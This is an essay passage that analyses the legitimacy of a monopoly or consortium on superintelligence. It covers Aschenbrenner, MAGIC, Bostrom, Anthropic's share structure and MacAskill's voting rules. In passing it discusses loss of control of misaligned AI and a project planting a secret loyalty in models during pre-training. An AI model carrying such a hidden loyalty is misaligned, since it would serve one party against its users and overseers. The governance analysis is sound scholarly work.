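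Rapid change also makes elections a weaker check. Aschenbrenner imagines AI systems making ten years of progress in one. At that rate, a president's four-year term would contain forty years of progress, and voters who disliked the results could not undo most of them at the next election.

People abroad can't vote in American elections, yet Aschenbrenner's project would enforce limits on superintelligence around the world and stop Russia, Iran and North Korea from using their own superintelligence to threaten others. Self-defence might justify much of that, but it wouldn't entitle Americans to decide which AI Indonesians may use for medicine.

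He proposes that close allies join an arrangement like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone without each other's consent. Other countries would get civilian benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. A veto would give the allies real influence, but the other countries would be accepting terms from a country about to become overwhelmingly powerful. Hatz describes how a similar offer, the Baruch Plan, failed in 1946. It would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance.

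### Whoever is in office

Aschenbrenner says the country will need the government to take charge "regardless of the Administration". He has to say this because his argument is about institutions. If the project were legitimate only under a wise president, its legitimacy would depend on that president's character, and Aschenbrenner refuses to rely on the character of a company's chief executive.

Patel applied this test in June 2024, when he thought Donald Trump was the most likely president for 2025. He said that if one developer had a year's lead, he would worry about Altman or Amodei controlling superintelligence, but would also be very concerned about Trump controlling it. Trump's supporters can run the same test by imagining Bernie Sanders as president. Anyone who would accept the project under only one of the two men doesn't really believe that the institutions are enough.

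Aschenbrenner answered that a president, unlike a chief executive, has to deal with Congress, the courts and the First Amendment. Patel replied that American institutions have nearly broken several times and that dictatorship has been the normal condition of mankind. He also turned the Burkean argument around, saying that anyone who trusts tested arrangements should be slow to end the balance between government and private industry, which has lasted for centuries too. This seems right, because under that balance the government has the most powerful weapons but doesn't own the industries everybody depends on, and a single AI project would combine the two.

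The choice between a president and a chief executive also leaves out other possibilities, such as several companies under strict regulation. Aschenbrenner rejects these mainly because he thinks competing companies would cut corners on safety and let China steal their models, which is a different argument from the one about elected authority. Without the argument about safety and China, his premises show that no private person has a right to decisive military power and that an elected government may prevent anyone from acquiring it. That would justify a lot of regulation, but it doesn't follow that the government may have the power itself, since some kinds of power may be too great for anyone to hold alone.

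### The nuclear comparison

Defenders of government command can point out that one elected person already has the power to kill millions of people. As Gibbons explains, the US president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, and can do so from anywhere on Earth. If an election can authorise that power, it might seem odd to deny that it can authorise command of an AI project.

But according to Gibbons, most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to strike first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. The usual defence of sole authority is that a president may have only minutes to respond to an attack. Few decisions in an AI project would be that urgent. Aschenbrenner's own example of a hard choice, whether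 to delay a training run by three months, would leave plenty of time to consult a committee.

A dictatorship can also have a clear chain of command. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch nuclear weapons, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The chain makes it clear whom officers must obey, but it doesn't justify that person's position at the top.

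Harris and Harris recommend the nuclear system as a source of ideas but are careful about its limits. They note that it is more flexible than most people think, because base commanders or similar officers can launch in some circumstances. Harris and Harris would let an AI project delegate narrow, urgent decisions in the same way. But the people who operate nuclear weapons mostly decide where to aim and whether to launch, while someone instructing an AI can ask for almost anything. Codes and keys could therefore confirm that an order came from the president without showing that a president should be able to give it.

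The most important difference is that nuclear weapons are nearly useless for governing. A president can threaten to destroy a foreign city, but can't use a warhead to watch the opposition, win an argument or run the tax system. That is probably a large part of why presidents have had these weapons for eighty years without becoming dictators. Superintelligence would be useful for all three of those tasks, so democracy's survival alongside nuclear weapons is only weak evidence that it would survive a president with superintelligence.

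The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a better precedent for elected control of AI than the president's launch authority. Through the Act, Congress moved the bomb programme from the army to a civilian commission whose members needed the Senate's approval. The commission also had to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". Truman signed the Act almost a year after he used the bomb on Hiroshima.

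## Whether greater safety could justify a monopoly

Aschenbrenner's other argument for a single project, about safety and theft, is based on the results of a monopoly, so a president, a company or a council of states could each use it.

Developers who race one another have little time for safety work, because whoever pauses falls behind. A project without rivals could pause, and it could keep all its models behind one set of defences. If a mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone, it is worth giving up a lot, including competition, to avoid it.

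There is good evidence that the race puts pressure on developers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock-market listing documents that it will let outside evaluators in, but won't adopt the rest of Amodei's plan for slowing down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. So a company whose official purpose is to develop AI responsibly evidently thinks it can't risk slowing down alone. Whether a monopoly is the right way to end the race is a separate question.

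### One facility and a ban on the rest

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a treaty that would create the world's only facility for advanced AI and forbid everyone else to build it. They would exclude other developers because they think auditing a model after it has been trained, as many proposals suggest, is too late. In their view, a model could gain dangerous abilities during training, so somebody has to watch constantly and be ready to stop the training. They conclude that stopping uncontrolled progress requires both a monopoly and a moratorium on all other advanced development.

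The moratorium would cover any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4, released seven months earlier, had taken about twenty times that many. Companies therefore could not have trained even another model like the ones they were selling. Cloud companies would refuse larger jobs, member states would control the supply of AI chips, and the limit would fall as algorithms improved. Narrow AI, such as software that reads medical scans, would stay legal.

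Inside the facility, researchers would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4 and try to reproduce their abilities in designs that people can understand and keep within bounds. They would build something more capable only after proving the current system safe. If they couldn't prove it, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work in separate groups on computers with no internet connection, accept monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison for leaking secrets.

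Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that they had little empirical evidence that safer designs would work. They also expected a variety of research groups to make faster progress on safety than a single centre, which weakens the case for a monopoly whose whole purpose is safety. They suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a possible compromise.

The argument also has a gap, because even if somebody must be able to abort a training run, more than one organisation could be allowed to train. A regulator could station inspectors in five companies' data centres and let them stop any run. In MAGIC, the moratorium ends the race, and it could exist without the facility. The facility is mostly meant to produce benefits, such as new medicines, that would give countries a reason to sign.

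Andrea Miotti's later proposals put the ban first. A month after MAGIC, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted an agreement whose main provision was a worldwide limit on training compute. *A Narrow Path*, an October 2024 plan that Miotti co-wrote, would first stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then set up stable international oversight, and only then work out how to build powerful AI under human control. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) calls for an outright prohibition with no exempt facility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also proposes a halt because of the same fear of extinction.

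Miotti's reason is that no technical solution is in sight for keeping people in control of AI vastly smarter than they are. If that is right, a monopoly would only change who loses control. So the safety case for a monopoly depends on the technical problem being one that companies in a race would fail to solve but a single unhurried project would solve. That may well be true, but nobody has shown that it is.

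### One Western project or several

A worldwide monopoly would need China's agreement, so a Western one is easier to imagine. In December 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one Western project with several. Their Forethought analysis, which they present as a rough research note, is also the source of the earlier point about rivals exposing malpractice.

The clearest benefit of centralising is less racing between Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit is smaller than it looks, partly because the government could regulate the race instead. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful. They scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

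The US government has since shown that it can block a company's model without owning the company. According to Miotti, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both. But a company can keep training new models after the government blocks an existing one, so this is only weak evidence that regulators could slow the race.

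The effect on the race with China could go either way. A country that is further ahead can pause for longer, and pooling Western chips might lengthen the American lead. But a merger would bring more bureaucracy and probably fewer new ideas. China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. And if the government had promised voters that the project would beat China, stopping at the crucial moment might be politically very hard. This last possibility weakens the safety argument most, because a monopoly isn't much better than a race if it is able to pause but unwilling to do so.

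On information security, a single project would have fewer systems to defend and would probably get the best protection the government can offer. But the government could also give that protection to several companies, or require them to pay for it. A single project would also be a more valuable target, so it would attract earlier and more determined attacks. Hadshar and Davidson guess that centralising would protect models better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the resources for a difficult theft and would want the models even more.

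Some readers replied in the online discussion that several companies are only as secure as the weakest of them. This seems right if the worry is that a terrorist will steal a model, since one stolen model is enough. Suppose three companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing a model in a given year. The chance of at least one loss would be 27 per cent, so a single project would be safer unless its prominence raised its own risk from 10 per cent to above 27 per cent. Government protection does not guarantee security, though. Miotti quotes the head of the National Security Agency as confirming that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

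Hadshar and Davidson treat concentration of power as the deciding argument against centralising. Centralising would remove competitors and tie the project closely to the government. The president could follow one project much more closely than five, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. The project's founding rules could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media, and could require it to publish its risk assessments. But a later leadership could drop those rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good models to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no convincing plan for stopping a hugely powerful project from ignoring its checks.

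They conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it is "probably net bad". They also think the choice between one project and several matters less than getting a good version of either.

### How likely a loss of control is

Whether greater safety could justify a monopoly depends largely on how dangerous AI is by itself. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, below 10 per cent. They accept that their conclusion could be wrong if this risk is large enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power.

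Whether greater safety could justify a monopoly depends heavily on the chance of losing control of AI without one. As an invented example, suppose a monopoly would cut that chance by a fifth but add five percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, the monopoly removes two points of risk and adds five. If it is 50 per cent, the monopoly removes ten points and adds five. Two people with the same political views could therefore disagree about the monopoly because one of them thinks losing control is more likely.

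Several readers argued that greater safety could justify a monopoly. If people lose control of superintelligence, it hardly matters how many of them ran the project, so someone who expects that outcome might accept a monopoly by almost any human group that made it less likely. This is a good argument, but it holds only if the monopoly is considerably more careful than the companies it replaced. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would be, because they expect the race with China to get worse.

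Another reader thought the comparison had missed the biggest effect of centralising, that it would greatly slow AI progress. This reader cited nuclear fusion, saying that one expensive design, the tokamak, had received most of the funding for half a century and crowded out alternatives that might have worked better. Others answered that fusion may simply be hard. If centralising did slow AI down, people worried about losing control of AI might welcome the extra time. But they couldn't also count on the project to stay ahead of China, and bureaucracy would slow the safety research too.

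### Confining the project to pre-training

Hadshar and Davidson think letting private companies fine-tune and sell a central project's models could keep some benefits of a monopoly with less danger. The project would do only pre-training and safety testing, and would have to share models close to the frontier. In a fuller version, more than five companies would compete, and the project could not sell to the public, charge monopoly prices or spend money on lobbying.

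Western companies would then compete on products, but none could start a race to train a bigger model. Customers could switch suppliers, and people outside the project would understand its models well enough to notice some kinds of abuse.

The project would still have the newest model before anyone else. In the fuller version, its safety testing would include building AI agents that do AI research, so an intelligence explosion could start inside the project. If the project planted a secret loyalty during pre-training, the loyalty might survive fine-tuning and appear in every company's products. Those companies would also depend on the project for their next model, which would make it harder for them to accuse it of wrongdoing.

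One of Hadshar and Davidson's ideas for restraining a leading developer is to make it sell the weights of any model that took a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.) This could help here because companies with their own copies could keep working if the project cut them off, though with older models.

Another alternative to a monopoly is for several companies to do their own pre-training but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. If that body could refuse everyone for six months, it could provide the pause that supporters of a monopoly want without having a model of its own. It would have to withstand lobbying from some of the richest companies, but a monopoly's overseers would face pressure from an even more powerful organisation.

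### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that instead of a government monopoly, one or more companies build AGI under government regulation, with shares that people and governments all over the world can buy. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell.

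Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. In the single-company version, the government could license only "AGI Corp", keep chips from its rivals and waive antitrust law so that AGI Corp could buy those rivals. The result would be a single project owned by shareholders, and it would end racing inside the host country about as well as nationalisation would.

Foreign rivals who owned part of the company would have something to lose by sabotaging it. Bostrom admits that part-ownership is not enough at present to make them give up their own projects. The company might also place data centres in several countries to make it harder for one government to seize them all, though this would presumably give spies more sites to attack.

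The model does spread power more widely than a national project. The company and its regulator could check each other, and other countries could hold a partial veto. In one scheme, each country in a group holds a cryptographic key, and the data centres keep running only while enough of those countries regularly send signed messages. Any two-thirds of the group could then halt the company, but no country could halt it alone.

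Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than nationalisation, which would leave out the 95.8 per cent of the world's people who don't live in the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership.

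This is a fair point about money but a weaker one about control. A poor American has as many votes for president as a rich one, whereas a poor person almost anywhere would have practically no votes in AGI Corp. Votes also needn't be proportional to ownership. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and might go to founders. He grants that in some countries a collaboration between governments might have "an intangible sense of greater legitimacy" than a foreign corporation.

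### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's stock-market listing is a partial test of this model. The company priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so it must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity.

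The new shareholders got a claim on the profits and very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, that has no economic value but carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the filing warns public shareholders they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". If a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears only after the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

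Each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of them. Afterwards the seven founders would together own roughly two per cent of the company but still have a majority of the votes. The pledge makes them less likely to use their power to get rich, but it doesn't reduce that power.

A Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects most of Anthropic's board. Its trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. But the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could originally change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe". Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

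A decent defence of this structure is that it lets the founders and trustees refuse if ordinary shareholders demand faster growth and less caution. While Anthropic has competitors, people who distrust its founders can also use another company's AI. But if Anthropic became AGI Corp, with the only licence to train frontier models, seven people would have an enormous say over a technology that everyone else relied on. Their claim to that power would be that they had founded the company and written its charter. Regulators could still restrict the company, but the public would have no vote on who ran it, and even people who bought shares couldn't remove the founders.

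### Whether a monopoly is good and who may run it

If one careful project would be much safer than several, it would be good for such a monopoly to exist. But this wouldn't establish that any particular person or group has the right to run it, since a president, a treaty council and Anthropic's founders could all make the same safety argument. In Simmons's terms, the argument could justify a type of project without making an actual one legitimate.

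It is also hard to tell whether a monopoly would be good without knowing who would run it. The safety argument relies on the project's ability to slow down, but whoever controls the project decides whether it does. A president who feared China might speed up, as might a chief executive who had promised investors rapid growth. One reader of Hadshar and Davidson's comparison thought the danger of a careless political appointee outweighed every advantage of an American project. Bostrom similarly accepts that the faster AI develops, the more the outcome depends on the values and competence of the people in key positions.

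The safety argument supports a monopoly only under a cautious principal, so somebody has to choose that principal and be able to replace one who turns reckless. A fair public process might take months, which an emergency wouldn't allow. But skipping it would also make the project less safe, because everyone would be relying on the caution of whoever gained control first.

A ban that exempted no project would also need authority, including power over other people's chips and data centres, and its enforcers could abuse that authority. But they wouldn't have a superintelligence, so the public would have a much better chance of removing them.

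## Authority by treaty: votes inside a consortium and people outside it

A consortium of states would have the consent of several governments, which neither an American president nor Anthropic's founders could offer. But that consent adds little legitimacy if the strongest member can ignore the others after they sign, and none for people whose governments never signed.

Most plans for a consortium are too vague to test in this way, but William MacAskill's is precise enough. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) gives vote shares, a list of major decisions and a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong and wants people to criticise them. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organisation that he and Hadshar describe in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*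 (Forethought, 2025).

### The Intelsat for AGI plan

Nine countries would found the project. Five founders, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence through the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply things that chip-makers can't do without. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because MacAskill thinks leaving it out would make China more likely to join. China, Taiwan and everyone else could buy shares later.

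The project would hire one or more existing developers and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would forbid any other training run above 10²⁷ operations, about fifty times what GPT-4 needed, unless the project approved it and could check that the new model couldn't automate AI research. MacAskill wants this monopoly partly so that the project can slow down during an intelligence explosion.

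Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, and a country's votes would match its equity.

| Holder | Share of equity | Does it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries do, companies and individuals don't |

A country outside the project is in good standing if it hasn't trained models above the limit without permission and hasn't attacked a member. Countries in good standing share the 10 per cent, with half divided equally and half in proportion to population. If nearly every country qualified, Kenya would get roughly 0.06 per cent.

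Ordinary decisions need more than half the votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Major decisions include choosing the developer, deploying a model, releasing its weights, rejecting a would-be member, judging whether a country is in good standing and amending the treaty. They also include setting limits on the model specification, such as a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any one country or person.

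### What the United States could decide alone

The calculations below use MacAskill's percentages but are not his. For ordinary decisions, the United States has 52 per cent of the vote and therefore always wins. Mathematicians who study weighted voting call such a member a dictator and the others dummies, because nothing the others do can change the result. MacAskill acknowledges that for most decisions "the US can decide what happens", and he thinks this would make the project quicker and easier to set up.

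Much depends on which decisions are ordinary. MacAskill's list covers deploying a model, but it doesn't clearly cover starting a training run, dividing computing power between safety research and other uses, or using the AI for AI research inside the project. The safety policy, which would be set by a two-thirds vote, might restrict some of these decisions. If it didn't, the United States could begin an intelligence explosion by an ordinary vote, and whoever instructed the American representative, presumably the president, would be the principal, much as in a national project.

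On major decisions the United States looks more constrained. If all shares are voted, it needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The other eight founders hold 15 points between them, so all nine would only just succeed. A no vote from almost any of the eight would mean the United States had to win over countries that joined later.

But companies' shares carry no votes. If companies buy the whole 23 per cent and those shares drop out of the count, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, and passes two-thirds by itself. The draft treaty also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, not of good standing, so the 10 per cent in reserve may carry no votes either.

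| Which shares vote | US share of the votes | What the US still needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 10% reserve | 52/90, or 57.8% | 8 points |
| All except 23% held by companies | 52/77, or 67.5% | Nothing |
| Neither the reserve nor the companies' 23% | 52/67, or 77.6% | Nothing |

If the reserve votes, companies would have to buy 22 of the 23 points to give the United States two-thirds of the vote, which is unlikely if many governments want shares. If the reserve doesn't vote, 12 points would be enough. Companies might well want that many shares in a monopoly on AGI, and MacAskill sets no limit on what they may buy.

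The United States might also start with two-thirds of the votes. The project would sell the 23 per cent in stages, so only the other 77 per cent would count on the first day, unless the total includes unsold shares. The first major decisions would be among the most important, since they would include which developer to hire and what the model specification must rule out.

In these cases only the founders' test restrains the United States. The test requires two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so the United States would need five of its eight allies, and any four founders could block a decision. New Zealand's vote counts as much in this test as that of the United States. More than any other voting rule, the test distinguishes the plan from an American project with foreign investors.

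MacAskill includes the founders' test in his main proposal, but the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the vote share. This may be an oversight in a note that he describes as work in progress. It would be a serious one, because amending the treaty is itself a major decision. With 67.5 per cent of the votes and no founders' test, the United States could rewrite the treaty, turn away new members and declare any outside country no longer in good standing.

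The treaty could easily fix this fault by including the founders' test and by counting unsold and non-voting shares as abstentions, which would hold the United States at 52 per cent. MacAskill would also give the founders kill switches and split the model weights among them, but physical safeguards are a strange substitute for a vote that the treaty could grant.

### How many leaders would have to agree

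MacAskill and Hadshar want several governments in charge mainly because this makes a dictatorship less likely. A footnote in *thoughts on agi and world government*, the version of their world government note posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a deliberately simple model. Suppose any democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If one leader is in charge, the risk is 20 per cent. If *n* leaders would all have to cooperate, the risk is 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 per cent for four leaders.

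The model is useful because *n* is the number of leaders whose agreement a would-be autocrat needs, which can be far smaller than the number of members. For ordinary decisions in Intelsat for AGI, *n* is one and the risk is still 20 per cent. For major decisions under the founders' test, *n* is six and the risk is about 0.006 per cent. Without that test, *n* goes back to one if the United States has two-thirds of the votes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also give the United States and China a veto each, but over a body that halts superintelligence instead of building it.

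The figure for six leaders is certainly too low, because it was calculated as if they were independent. Voters in allied democracies often shift in the same direction within a few years. A government with most of the votes could also threaten or reward the others, especially if their armies and hospitals relied on the project's AI. Still, an American president who needed five foreign governments would have a harder time than one who needed none, so the founders' test would be worth having even if it worked much less well than calculated.

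### A partnership without a monopoly

A consortium can form without the United States and without forbidding anyone else's work. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power that can't keep up with the frontier alone. By their estimate, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. A mid-sized country can rely on American or Chinese AI, which the supplier's government could cut off, or it can use less AI and fall behind.

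They think a group of middle powers could afford a third choice. They project that the most expensive training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading computing cluster about $20.6 billion. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, so the partnership might persuade many to come home. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that no middle power can match the United States or China, but that together they can preserve some control over their technology.

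The Blueprint is much vaguer than MacAskill's plan about who would decide what. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could grow with their contributions, as at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Some countries could be full founders and others only research partners. Member states would oversee appointed leaders, who would run the project day to day with "operational autonomy" and avoid the long search for consensus that has slowed other international projects. Abecassis and colleagues propose no voting rule, no list of decisions that need special majorities and no way to remove the leaders. They deliberately leave such choices, including whether to license the models or release them openly, to the founding members.

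These gaps would be alarming in a monopoly, but they matter less here. Airbus, one of the Blueprint's precedents, began as a joint European effort to compete with Boeing, and few people ask what gives it the right to build aircraft, since airlines can buy from other manufacturers. Similarly, a Brazilian who disliked the partnership's AI could use an American or Chinese model, and Brazil could train its own. The partnership would claim authority over its members' money, staff and data centres, and their parliaments can already authorise spending on all of these. A member could also leave without losing all access to frontier AI, so its continuing consent would be a real choice.

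The partnership needs less justification, but it still needs some. Abecassis and colleagues point out that citizens can't opt out of public services the way a firm can drop a supplier. If a member state used the partnership's model to assess taxes and teach children, its citizens would have a strong claim to a say in the model specification. And if the partnership ever pulled far ahead of everyone else, it would raise most of the same worries as a monopoly. Abecassis and colleagues write that it "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence", but this modest ambition doesn't limit its power.

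The partnership also does nothing to end the race, and would probably add a competitor to it. So it gives up the main benefit MacAskill hopes to get from a monopoly, which is time to slow down. Someone who thinks people are likely to lose control of AI could reasonably decide that an easier claim to legitimacy isn't worth losing that time.

### Who is owed a say

The nine founding countries of Intelsat for AGI have about 760 million people, roughly nine per cent of the world's population. MacAskill calls such a small group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. Whether the other 91 per cent have a right to a greater say depends on how a democracy should decide who gets a vote.

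The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* introduces it with an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Even if American voters fully supported the scheme, it seems wrong that people in the harmed countries should have no say. A project to build superintelligence would be a similar case, but it would affect far more than the weather.

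The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle for deciding whom to include, but he saw that it had strange implications. A friend from Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in American elections because the results affected their country so profoundly. Robert Goodin accepts something close to that. Nobody can know whom a decision will affect until the voters have made it, so Goodin would give a vote, through representatives, to everyone whom it might *possibly* affect. That would include nearly everyone in the world on many questions.

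*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* grants that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one but objects that it defeats the principle's purpose, which was to draw boundaries between electorates. This objection is serious when deciding who should vote on a school in Ohio. It has less force against a worldwide monopoly on superintelligence, which could change the work, safety and politics of every person alive, so it is quite plausible that everyone should be included.

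The same critique points out that if people's right to take part comes from their interests, they needn't all have equal votes. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. MacAskill's proposal weights votes by investment, which could give nearly the opposite result. A decision to release an AI that could replace call-centre workers would probably matter more in the Philippines, which has about 115 million people and a large call-centre industry, than in New Zealand, which has about five million people. But New Zealand would be one of the nine founders, while the Philippines would have perhaps 0.1 per cent of the equity.

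This mismatch may be common. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, expect the technology's effects to fall disproportionately on poorer countries with long-standing weaknesses such as fragile state institutions, although richer countries are building most of it.

A narrower answer, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people an authority coerces. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) uses it to argue that a democracy may not close its borders without justifying this to foreigners as well as citizens, because border guards use force against both. In his view, a democratic justification requires that the people under a coercive rule can actually take part in making it, not just that they could reasonably accept it.

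Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, think the all-subjected principle has its own difficulties and works best as part of the all-affected principle. The all-subjected principle is still useful for assessing a consortium because it is harder for outsiders to satisfy. Many policies affect foreigners without coercing them. Outsiders who could show that the consortium coerced them would have a claim even on this narrower view.

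### Exclusion as coercion

Abizadeh distinguishes coercive acts, which directly take an option away, from coercive threats, which warn people of a consequence if they choose it. If the consortium sabotaged a foreign data centre, that would be a coercive act. MacAskill's rule for outsiders looks like a coercive threat, because a country that trained frontier models without permission would lose all AI-related trade.

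A defender could reply that refusing to trade isn't coercion, because nobody has a right to buy another country's products and a club that keeps its benefits for members forces nothing on anyone else. The philosopher David Miller similarly replied to Abizadeh that stopping people from doing one thing while leaving them plenty of other options is prevention rather than coercion. The consortium would prevent frontier training and leave countries free to do nearly everything else. A country that never had the money for a 10²⁷ run would lose nothing at first.

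How good this reply is depends on what countries could do without the consortium's AI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, a country that loses access can use an alternative with little disadvantage. But MacAskill defines AGI as AI that does essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. A country without AGI in this sense would struggle to compete in almost any industry, so exclusion would be closer to a blockade.

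Besides refusing to trade with countries that aren't in good standing, which might include China and Russia, members would try to get non-members to promise not to supply them. A Malaysian firm willing to sell chip components to China could then lose its customer because of a vote in which Malaysia had no part. This is harder to describe as a club keeping its benefits to itself.

Some of this pressure could be legitimate self-defence. If a training run endangers everyone, other countries may try to stop it without giving the developer a vote. Withholding advanced chips fits that purpose quite closely. A ban on "any AI-related trade" is much broader, and could stop a country's hospitals from buying a medicine because the project's AI had designed it. Patients, many of whom also had no say in their government's training run, would suffer for it.

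Foreign access to a model can end quickly. According to Winter-Levy, the US order that cut off foreign access to Mythos and Fable came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced that institutions in fifteen partner countries could use Mythos. The government also kept OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, and later lifted both restrictions. Intelsat for AGI treats deploying a model as a major decision, so the founders might be able to resist an order like that, but countries in good standing would not have that protection.

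States outside a consortium might turn to other organizations. China backs the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which stresses equality and respect for sovereignty, whereas many Western-led bodies tie membership to human rights and democracy. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes this as a bet that many states prefer a body whose only condition for membership is sovereignty. The pool of potential members is large. According to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), 118 of the 193 UN members have taken no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives, and most of them are in the Global South.

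### Benefits in place of a vote

Under MacAskill's proposal, countries outside the consortium that are in good standing would get part of the profits, cheap but restricted access to models, permission to trade in products made with AI, and a fair share of resources that become valuable because of AI. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. One purpose is to give these countries less reason to steal the model weights, race ahead unsafely or attack. MacAskill also says that sharing is fairer and would improve people's lives.

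The shares would be very unequal. If no outside country buys equity and the project pays out profits in proportion to holdings, the United States gets 52 per cent for about 340 million people, and the roughly 7.4 billion people outside the founding countries get 10 per cent. Each American's share is then more than a hundred times the average outsider's. Americans would have paid for their equity, while outsiders would get theirs free, so this isn't simply theft. A tenth of an enormous sum could also make many poor countries much richer than they are.

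Giving people a share of the profits doesn't authorise anyone to rule them, for the same reason that the benevolent engineers' yearly payments didn't. The consortium has a somewhat better case than the engineers, because a government could formally accept its terms. That acceptance would do more to justify the consortium's authority if the government could reasonably refuse, and less where people live under a dictator, who would sign for them and might keep the money.

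A rule can be good even if whoever made it lacked the authority to do so. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that Google and the European Union both say AI should not reinforce biases. The content is much the same, but who makes the rule, and on what grounds, may matter a great deal for democratic legitimacy. Similarly, a consortium could treat outsiders well and still have no right to decide alone what counts as treating them well.

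The benefits are also insecure. The project would judge who was in good standing, and it could change the 10²⁷ limit as algorithms improved. A country might build its economy around the project's AI and then lose all the benefits in a vote it couldn't take part in. The promise to respect sovereignty is probably the most valuable, but a country that gave up frontier AI would have almost no way to punish the project for breaking it.

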